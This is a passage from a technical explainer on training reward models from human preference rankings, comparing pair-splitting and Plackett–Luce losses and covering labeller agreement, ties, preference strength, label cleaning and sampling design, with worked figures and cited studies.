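If the labeller misreads A and overrates it, that one mistake makes A more likely to be ranked above each of B, C and D. If the labeller judged the three pairs on separate occasions, the mistake would affect only one of them.

When a ranking of responses A, B and C is split into pairs, the resulting labels depend on one another. Suppose the three responses are equally good. A then ranks above B in half of all rankings and above C in half. If these results were independent, A would rank above both in a quarter of rankings, but it does so in a third, because each response is equally likely to come first. Some labels are fully determined by others. If A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C, but pair splitting still counts A over C as a separate label.

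Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter, so it can be used to calculate how much precision is lost because of the dependence. The next table gives the number of independent comparisons, each between two of the K responses picked at random, that would determine the responses' scores as precisely as one label. These numbers are calculated assuming that the responses are equally good and that each has its own score to estimate.

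| Label and loss | Formula | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K, softmax | 2(K−1)/K | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking, pair splitting | 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | 2(K−H) | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Pairs that the ranking implies | K(K−1)/2 | 6 | 36 |

H stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs but only about as much information as 11 or 12 independent ones. Ranking still saves reading time. In the earlier example of Reddit summaries, ranking four summaries takes 26 seconds of reading for each independent comparison's worth of information, against 80 seconds for a single pair. Picking only the best of four takes 67 seconds by the same measure, so most of the saving comes from having the labeller rank the rest. These figures would change if some responses were clearly better than others.

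### Overfitting within a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues first treated the pairs as separate observations. They shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset and trained the reward model on it once. According to their preprint, that single pass was enough to make the model overfit, so it fitted its training labels but predicted new ones less well.

In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. A footnote explains that shuffling scatters these pairs through the dataset, so the same response can contribute to eight separate updates. Developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, but with shuffled pairs, each response appears several times within that single pass.

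To stop the overfitting, Ouyang and colleagues treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, the program computes all 36 pairwise losses from those scores, and the mean loss contributes to a single update. They report that the overfitting stopped and that accuracy and loss on held-out labels improved a lot.

The change also saves computation. Scoring both responses in each of the 36 pairs separately would take 72 forward passes (runs of the network on one prompt and response) instead of nine. The main text of the conference version gives only this reason. But avoiding overfitting is the more important reason to keep a prompt's pairs together when training a reward model on rankings, because faster hardware doesn't solve overfitting.

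For rankings of equal length, grouping the pairs changes only the timing of the updates. The total loss over the dataset stays the same, and it still treats the pairs as independent when they aren't. The improvement therefore suggests that the repeated updates caused the problem, rather than the false assumption of independence. The best-of-four and Plackett–Luce losses don't have this problem, because each label contributes a single term, which can't be spread across the dataset.

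### Is the full-ranking likelihood more efficient?

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare pair splitting with the Plackett–Luce likelihood mathematically. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly. Under these conditions, both methods converge on the true weights. The error is roughly proportional to the square root of d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of rankings.

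If rankings follow Plackett–Luce, pair splitting converges even though it ignores the dependence between pairs, because any two responses taken alone follow Bradley–Terry with the same scores. At the true scores, each response therefore wins as many pairs on average as the model predicts, and the average push is zero. Dependence doesn't affect this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its terms are related. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) describes pair splitting as a moment estimator, one that works by matching averages. Relatedly, *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) says that extracting pairs from larger choices is useful because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

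Dependence does affect how much the estimates vary from one dataset to another. The Plackett–Luce loss uses the actual probability of the observed rankings, and standard theory shows that, for large samples, no estimator of pair splitting's type can have a lower variance than the Plackett–Luce estimator. Zhu and colleagues apply this result and write out both variances, but they don't express the advantage as a percentage. If all K responses are equally good, pair splitting needs about 6% more rankings than Plackett–Luce to reach the same precision when K is 4, and 14% more when K is 9. The figure approaches 33% as K grows.

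The proof of lower variance holds only in the limit of many rankings. For a finite number, Zhu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error. Their bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K² compared with the bound for pair splitting, where K is the number of responses, so the factor is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine. They think this factor comes from a loose proof, not a weakness of the method.

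They also ran a simulation with rankings of four and of nine responses, using 10 to 500 samples. They drew the features and the true weights at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Both methods converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin for nine responses than for four.

A more precise reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. The convergence results measure error only on the kinds of difference between responses that the labels cover, so the score of a rarely compared response can be very inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring one falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many pairwise labels there are. Using full rankings doesn't remove the problem in general. Lowering the scores of responses unlike those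 in the data helps, and Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training as a rough way of doing this.

### When the conditions fail

Neither condition holds exactly in practice. Training the whole network changes the features along with the weights, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge and leave as an open question. The theory also covers the case where the number of weights stays fixed as the number of rankings grows, whereas InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

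If labellers don't follow Plackett–Luce, the two losses can lead to different scores even with unlimited data, and the lower-variance loss may converge to the wrong scores. Suppose a labeller ranks A, B and C by first eliminating the worst response and then the worse of the remaining two. Let the true scores be 2, 1 and 0, and let each elimination follow a softmax over the negated scores. Each pair then follows Bradley–Terry, so pair splitting recovers the true gaps of 1 and 1. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the same rankings gives gaps of about 1.00 and 0.90, however many rankings are collected, because it assumes that the labeller picks the best response first.

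The error in this example is small, and other labelling habits could favour Plackett–Luce or the best-of-four loss. If labellers pick the best response carefully and order the rest at random, the best-of-four loss ignores no useful information, while both full-ranking losses pull the lower scores together. Labellers are more likely to be careless in this way when rankings are long. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, and some of InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine.

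### Experiments in 2026

The most direct comparison of the Plackett–Luce loss and pair splitting comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked groups of three, four or five images by how much progress they showed on the task. The researchers trained reward models on these rankings with each method, keeping the ranking size, number of rankings and sampling procedure the same. They repeated every run with five random seeds and measured how often the final policy succeeded.

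| Task | K | Plackett–Luce | Pair splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Pair splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54%, against 52% for Plackett–Luce. Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.045), and correcting for the nine tests raised p to 0.405. This row is weak evidence that the full likelihood can help, because nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time. Katkuri and colleagues cite it as evidence but advise caution.

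The experiment was also too insensitive to easily detect the advantage that theory predicts, which is a saving of a few percent in the number of rankings. Katkuri and colleagues trained another reward model on four single pairs per round, while the rankings of five implied 40 pairs per round. The average success rate across the three tasks was 55% with the single pairs and 54% with the rankings of five under Plackett–Luce, so even ten times as many pairs made no visible difference. Higher success rates were possible, since a policy trained on the simulator's true reward closed the door every time. The labels also came from a model looking at images, so the results are weak evidence about how people rank text.

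On text, *MoPLEx* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for rankings. It fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, in which different groups of labels follow different scores, and compares it with several mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt, the Plackett–Luce mixture predicted the order of the six pairs in each ranking with an accuracy 15.2% higher on average than the Bradley–Terry mixtures. This is a relative gain, so an accuracy of 60% would rise to about 69%.

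The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because a mixture model also has to infer which group each label belongs to. A ranking of four responses gives more evidence about the group than a single pair does, and *MoPLEx* was 43.7% better than the Bradley–Terry mixtures at this grouping. Its more accurate predictions may come largely from better grouping, which wouldn't help a developer who trains a single reward model on everyone's labels.

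Katkuri and colleagues also describe two earlier papers whose results favor different methods. Lee, Yi and Oh found that pair splitting was faster to compute and performed better in practice than Plackett–Luce on the same rankings, even though their theory predicts that longer rankings make learning more efficient. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that when preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some of them can greatly change a model's predictions for other comparisons, and that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley–Terry.

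A developer with human rankings of text could run a cleaner test by training two reward models on the same rankings, changing only the loss, and comparing their accuracy on new labels. The test would need many rankings and repeated runs, because for rankings of four responses, the expected advantage of one loss over the other is only about as large as the gain from 6% more data.

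## How consistent are the labels, and what is done with ties and strength of preference?

All the losses described so far treat a label as a noisy reading of the gap between two scores. The amount and type of noise determine how many labels a developer needs and how much to trust the fitted scores. Researchers usually measure noise by how often two people give the same label to the same responses, but this figure means little without knowing how often they would agree by guessing.

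### How often labellers agree

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four responses, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. These higher figures are for choices between two responses, where two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

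Cohen's kappa (κ) puts such figures on a common scale. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values below assume that guessers choose every option equally often and that the InstructGPT figures count agreement on pairs.

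| Who agreed with whom | Choice | Agreement | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with one another (Ziegler and colleagues) | Best of four | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with hired labellers, sentiment | Best of four | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Researchers with hired labellers, summaries | Best of four | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| InstructGPT training labellers | Pair | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
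| InstructGPT held-out labellers | Pair | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

The researchers' 60% on four responses is as far above chance as the training labellers' 72.6% on two.

Some recent datasets report higher agreement, under easier conditions. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, reports about 80% agreement from a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs, with a rubric to guide the labellers. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two of them both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time, but with ties counted as a third label, κ was only 0.49. High raw agreement can also be no better than chance. On one question in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer 97.75% of the time, but both chose one answer so often that they would be expected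 to agree 97.77% of the time by chance.

Agreement also limits how well any reward model can predict labels. If each labeller independently picks the more popular response with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means that p is 0.836, so a perfect reward model would predict 83.6% of labels. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, a perfect model would predict only 72.6%. An accuracy between 70% and 80% on new labels may therefore be close to the best possible.

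### Careless errors, close calls and effects of order

Some labellers don't read carefully. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 judgments from people comparing chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal details, and removed 151 because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Careful labellers also disagree when two responses are close in quality, as responses from a single policy often are. Ziegler and colleagues report significant disagreement even between people who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent.

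Labellers disagree partly because of lasting differences in what they value, but those differences can't explain why one person gives different answers on different days. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). If they had first called a response "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better". Close calls would produce this pattern, but with so few pairs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The other 32% weren't all reversals, because participants could also call two responses about the same. The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to train and test their reward model.

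The order in which responses appear can also affect the choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people judged most pairs. The average judgment favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Labellers may have preferred what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The labellers' separate helpfulness ratings favoured the second response by a similar margin, but the same people had seen both responses in the same order, so the ratings fit either explanation.

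Language models used as judges can be much more sensitive than people to the order of the responses. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for such models, compared with about 5% in their own human data. A common precaution is to show the model each pair in both orders and record a tie if its choice changes.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected 1-to-7 ratings and, independently, direct comparisons of the same responses. They converted the ratings into comparisons, so a 5 against a 4 counts as a win and two 5s count as a tie. In the introduction, they report that the two formats disagree 58% of the time for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their detailed results reverse these figures, giving 59.4% for people (500 comparisons) and 58% for the model (42,000 comparisons).

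Neither figure is the share of reversed preferences. The human results break down as follows:

| Ratings imply | Direct comparison gives | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A tie | A tie | 13.3% |
| A winner | The same winner | 27.3% |
| A tie | A winner | 27.5% |
| A winner | A tie | 17.5% |
| A winner | The other response | 14.2% |

In three quarters of the conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Many of these need not be contradictions, since a labeller can give two responses a 5 and still prefer one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labellers showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Reversals are still common in Bansal and colleagues' data. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases.

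Much of this conflict may be ordinary disagreement rather than an effect of format. Bansal and colleagues also checked one labeller's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format seems to reduce agreement little more than changing the labeller does. Random labels with the same share of ties would score about 55%. The 62.7% and 63.1% figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority of three is less noisy than one person. But when Wang and colleagues had the same people rate both responses and then compare them in one sitting, the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

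The format used for evaluation can also change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often the picks beat a reference model's responses. When people judged by direct comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points over unselected responses, and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0.

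### What noise does to the scores

Disagreement over close calls does no harm to a Bradley–Terry fit, because the model infers the size of a gap from how often labellers disagree. Careless errors do, because they also occur on easy pairs. Suppose a labeller flips each label by accident with probability ε. The share of labels that favour the better response becomes

$$P_{\text{observed}}=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

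With ε = 0.1, fitting each pair on its own gives these gaps:

| True gap Δ | Share without flips | Share with flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 2.14 |

Random flips shrink every gap but keep the order of the responses, provided fewer than half the labels are flipped. Large gaps shrink most. If 10% of labels are flipped, the expected share favoring the better response can't exceed 0.9, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.20. Because the gaps shrink by different proportions, the reward model can't fit all the pairs exactly with a single set of scores. Flips also make each label less informative, so measuring a small gap at this error rate takes about 1.6 times as many labels.

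Smaller gaps keep the best policy closer to the reference model. In the earlier example, where the reference model generates A 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy generates A with probability 0.649 when the gap is 1 and 0.541 when the gap is 0.78.

Systematic bias shifts the scores instead of shrinking the gaps between them. Suppose response B is better than A by 0.3, but labellers treat A's confident tone as worth 0.5. The fitted scores then put A ahead by 0.2, and collecting more labels makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

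If the software shuffles the responses, an order effect helps each of them equally often and acts as noise. At the size seen in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it would shrink a gap of 1 to about 0.996. If one model's responses always came second, the same effect would raise that model's scores.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry loss cannot represent a label of "about the same". Wang and colleagues offered no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers and make labellers look harder for differences. More often, developers collect ties and then discard them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests automated judges on 6,858 human comparisons of websites built by pairs of models, removed every tie. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses before training with DPO.

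Two older statistical models give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model, a labeller calls a tie unless the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α. With the same errors as in Bradley–Terry, this gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(B\succ A)=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

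$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, chose α = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the two models predict:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Fitted gap if ties are dropped |
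|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 1.47 |
| Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties may therefore distort the scores, depending on why labellers choose them. If ties follow the Davidson model, the remaining labels still give the correct gap, but if labellers can't perceive small differences, as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties exaggerates the gap by almost half. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias in measured preference strength and proposes a correction, but leaves testing on ties labelled by humans to future work.

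When a labeller calls A and B a tie, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both push the gap between the two responses' scores towards zero. At a gap of 1, the push is 0.366 under Rao–Kupper and 0.122 under Davidson. Counting the tie as half a win for each response in the ordinary loss has a similar effect, with a push of 0.231.

Chen and colleagues tested these models with DPO on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better version marked as preferred, made the trained models worse. Adding them with either tie-aware loss did not, and it kept the trained models closer to the reference model. Theory predicts this, because a true tie implies a score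 gap of zero, and under DPO a zero gap means that the relative probabilities of the two responses are the same as in the reference model. The experiments show that developers can keep ties safely, but not that they lose much by dropping them. The ties also came from automatic scores, so they may not resemble those that people report.

### Using the strength of a preference

Labellers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose among seven options. Six ran from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", coded as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the seventh meant that neither response was valid. For each pair, Wang and colleagues took the three most similar judgments and rounded their mean. They dropped the 10% of pairs for which even these three judgments were more than two points apart, and the 22% for which the mean rounded to zero. A pair with judgments of −1, −1 and 1 was therefore dropped,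 even though two of the three labellers preferred Response 1.

Agreement, measured by a version of κ that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.843 after the first steps and 0.878 after the last. Much of this rise comes from the procedure itself, which selects judgments for being similar, so 0.489 is a better guide to how consistently people judge strength of preference.

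Wang and colleagues tried two ways of putting the strength m (1, 2 or 3) into the loss. The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, subtracts it from the score gap. Their own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The table shows the push on each score when the preferred response already leads by 1.

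| Stated strength | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Better (2) | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.538 |
| Much better (3) | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |

The two losses differ more when the gap is large. At a gap of 4, a "much better" label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.269 under the margin loss, but only 0.054 under the scaled loss. With a fixed margin, the margin loss uses the Rao–Kupper formula for the probability of a win.

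The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a label m times, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose that on many similar pairs, 70% of labels call the first type of response slightly better and 30% call the second type much better. The ordinary loss puts the first type ahead by 0.85. The scaled loss puts the second type ahead by 0.25, because it counts the 30% three times, giving them a weight of 90% against 70%.

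On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 response pairs, the reward model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, against 91.5 for both the ordinary and the margin loss. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised the scores to 93.7 for the scaled loss, 92.7 for the ordinary loss and 93.0 for the margin loss. The scaled loss scored highest both times, by about a point, which is not far above the sampling error of a test this size. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so on this dataset absolute ratings were about as useful as graded comparisons.

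If several people label each pair, the developer can use their votes as a soft label. When three of four labellers prefer A, the loss weights A's win by 0.75 and B's by 0.25. The loss is then lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.10. If the developer kept only the majority verdict, the pair would look unanimous, and no finite gap would minimize the loss.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of strengths. They rank whole comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and apply the Plackett–Luce model to the score gaps, with a fixed gap of 0 in last place. Suppose the reward model gives one comparison a gap of 2 and another a gap of 0.5. The probability of ranking the first above the second is

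$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1}=0.736\times0.622=0.458$$

The reverse order has a probability of 0.145, so if a labeller marked the second preference as stronger, training would push the second gap to become larger than the first. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Because only the order matters, the method doesn't require one labeller's "much better" to equal another's, and it can rank each labeller's comparisons separately.

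Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments per pair, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Ranking pairs by how many of the four labellers agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. It matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the strength that labellers stated ("slight" or "clear") gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking by how quickly labellers answered did poorly, perhaps because their times included writing justifications.

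Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that stated strength of preference had little effect because people report it inconsistently and because unbalanced labels left fewer usable rankings. Agreement among labellers is a better measure, but it is expensive because each pair needs four judgments. The experiment doesn't show whether single labels for four times as many pairs would work better at the same cost. The main comparison also lacks a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels, which would use the same agreement data more simply.

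### Cleaning labels on a large scale

Public preference datasets contain many doubtful labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several of these datasets against an independent reward model and found that the model's scores often contradicted GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and the average human ratings in HelpSteer. Either the ratings or the scores could be wrong in these cases, so the pairs are worth checking.

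Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public preference pairs. In an experiment on an early version of the collection, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their initial reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

In the first stage of curation, which covered about a million pairs, people checked a small set using search engines, code execution and other language models, but made the final decisions themselves. The team then tested the current reward model on this set. For each pair the model got wrong, the software retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs, and it retrieved fewer for pairs the model got right with confidence. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. The team ran this cycle eight times, retraining the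 reward model on the new labels.

The second stage used no human labour. A pair stayed in the dataset if the best reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged it again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further. The two stages left 26 million pairs.

Experiments on a single cycle suggest that the human work mattered most. Human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The value of human labels depended heavily on the labellers' instructions and tools. Labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the batches of data used. The gain was 1.1 points when labellers also had notes on what a good response to each prompt needed, and 3.2 when they had search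 engines and other tools as well. Some inconsistency in ordinary labels may therefore come from asking people to judge claims they cannot check.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on pairs that the curation had rejected and added these pairs to the training data. Their largest model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and its score on the benchmark built from real users' preferences rose from 77.3 to 79.8. Random labels would have stayed random when reversed and taught the model nothing, so many of the rejected labels must have been systematically wrong by the standards of these benchmarks.

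## How many responses should be sampled per prompt, and from which model?

Before buying labels, a developer has to decide how many prompts to use, how many responses to sample for each, which model to sample them from, and which pairs of responses are worth paying people to compare. The choice of loss function can't make up for comparisons missing from the dataset.

### One budget, two plans

A developer can get 600 pairs by ranking four responses to each of 100 prompts, since each ranking gives six pairs, or by comparing two responses to each of 600 prompts. The table uses the reading times from the earlier Reddit example, a minute for a post and ten seconds for each summary. It counts a ranking of four as 3.6 independent comparisons, because the six pairs depend on one another.

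| Plan | Prompts | Pairs | Independent comparisons | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four responses per prompt | 100 | 600 | 360 | 2.8 |
| Two responses per prompt | 600 | 600 | 600 | 13.3 |
| Four responses per prompt, same reading time | 480 | 2,880 | 1,728 | 13.3 |

For the same number of pairs, 600 prompts with two responses each give better data than 100 prompts with four, but take almost five times as long to read. For the same reading time, ranking four responses per prompt gives nearly three times as much information as comparing two, though it covers 20% fewer prompts.

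Labellers also need time to decide. Sorting four responses takes about 4.7 pairwise decisions on average, while a pair takes one. With these reading times, ranking four responses still uses a labeller's time better unless each decision takes nearly three minutes. If the prompt takes only three seconds to read and each response five, the break-even point falls to 22 seconds per decision. Pairs are therefore more likely to be the better choice when prompts and responses are short but the responses are hard to judge.

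The other consideration is how much preferences vary from prompt to prompt. People may like brief answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average preference for brevity, which varies between prompts with variance τ², and each independent comparison adds noise with variance σ². With n prompts and the equivalent of m independent comparisons on each, the variance of the estimate is roughly

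$$\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}{n}$$

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both. In the last two rows of the table, ranking four responses per prompt gives the more precise estimate until τ² reaches about 2.6 times σ². Above that threshold, 600 prompts with two responses each give the more precise estimate. For the three-second question, the threshold is about 0.7 times σ².

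### Evidence from test sets

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off for the data used to test reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the "golden" model, whose scores were treated as true, and the other nine as imperfect proxies. They then checked whether the proxies that did better on a test set also produced policies that scored higher under the golden model.

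Wen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between test accuracy and policy quality. With two responses per prompt, it was 0.635 when the policy picked the best of several samples and 0.642 when the policy was trained with PPO. With five responses per prompt, it rose to 0.656 and 0.671, but this comparison favours five responses because the test set is larger. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt still generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

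They also fixed the labelling budget, measured as the number of pairwise comparisons a noisy simulated labeller needed to sort the responses. More responses per prompt then helped best-of-n selection, though the benefit faded quickly, and gave no significant advantage for PPO. This measure leaves out the main saving from ranking, which is less time spent reading prompts, so it probably understates the value of extra responses.

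These results concern evaluation, where a few hundred prompts may be enough to tell good reward models from bad ones. Variety is likely to matter more in training data, because the reward model has to learn about every kind of prompt and response it will later score.

### When the labels miss a kind of response

A reward model can be accurate on the responses people compared and badly wrong on others. This happens in the example, mentioned earlier, that Zhu and colleagues use to prove that a policy can fail no matter how many labels there are. Its four responses can be pictured as answers to the egg question, each either hedged or direct, and with or without a useful tip. Hedging lowers the true score by 1, and a tip raises it by 0.1.

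Almost all the labels compare the two hedged responses. Just one compares a hedged response with a direct one, neither with a tip. The true gap in that comparison is 1, so the labeller prefers the hedged response with probability 0.269. If that happens, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives these scores:

| Response | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged, with a tip | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Hedged, no tip | −1.0 | 1.36 |
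| Direct, no tip | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, with a tip | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fit is right about the tip, which thousands of labels cover, but wrong about hedging, which only one label covers. (Zhu and colleagues cap the size of the weights because the single label would otherwise push the score for hedging to infinity.) A greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted score, chooses the hedged response with a tip and loses 1 point compared with the best response. With a large dataset this happens about 27% of the time, and more comparisons between the two hedged responses don't make it less likely.

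A pessimistic policy judges each response by a low estimate of its score. For a response y to a given prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta^{\top}(\phi(y)-v)-c\sqrt{(\phi(y)-v)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi(y)-v)}$$

Here φ(y) lists the response's features, $\hat\theta$ their fitted weights, and v the features of a reference response. The matrix Σ summarizes the differences in features within the labelled pairs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. The square root is large when few labelled pairs differ in the way y differs from the reference. The factor c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels.

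The direct response without a tip is the reference. Many labels cover the effect of adding a tip, so the deduction for that change shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. The deduction for hedging never shrinks, because only one label covers it. The pessimistic policy therefore picks the direct response with a tip, and Zhu and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall falls in proportion to 1/√n.

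The choice of reference matters greatly. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the features that occur most often in the data as the reference, which here belong to the hedged response without a tip. Relative to that response, adding a tip is a safe improvement, while switching to a direct answer is risky. Under the same formula, the pessimistic policy would then pick a hedged response, even if the single label had correctly favoured the direct one. Pessimism protects a policy from poorly covered responses, but it can't establish that one of them is better.

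Collecting eleven comparisons between hedged and direct responses instead of one reduces the chance that most of them favour hedging from 27% to about 5%. The KL penalty acts as a rough form of pessimism, but it helps only if people have compared the kinds of response that the reference model writes.

### Current policy, older policy or another model?

As training changes the policy, its responses gradually stop resembling those sampled from the original model. For the positive-sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues let the policy reach a divergence of 10 from the original model. The trained policy's typical responses were around 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the original model, so a sample from the original would rarely include one like them.

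The researchers compared two ways of collecting labels. In offline collection, labellers judged only responses from the original model. In online collection, they kept judging responses from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training, using all the labels collected so far. Three quarters of the labels added during training arrived by the halfway point. Labellers from the same pool then compared the two final policies on 1,024 inputs per task, and the majority vote of three labellers decided each comparison.

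| Task | Preferred online policy | Preferred offline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 65% | 35% |
| Positive sentiment | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 52% | 48% |

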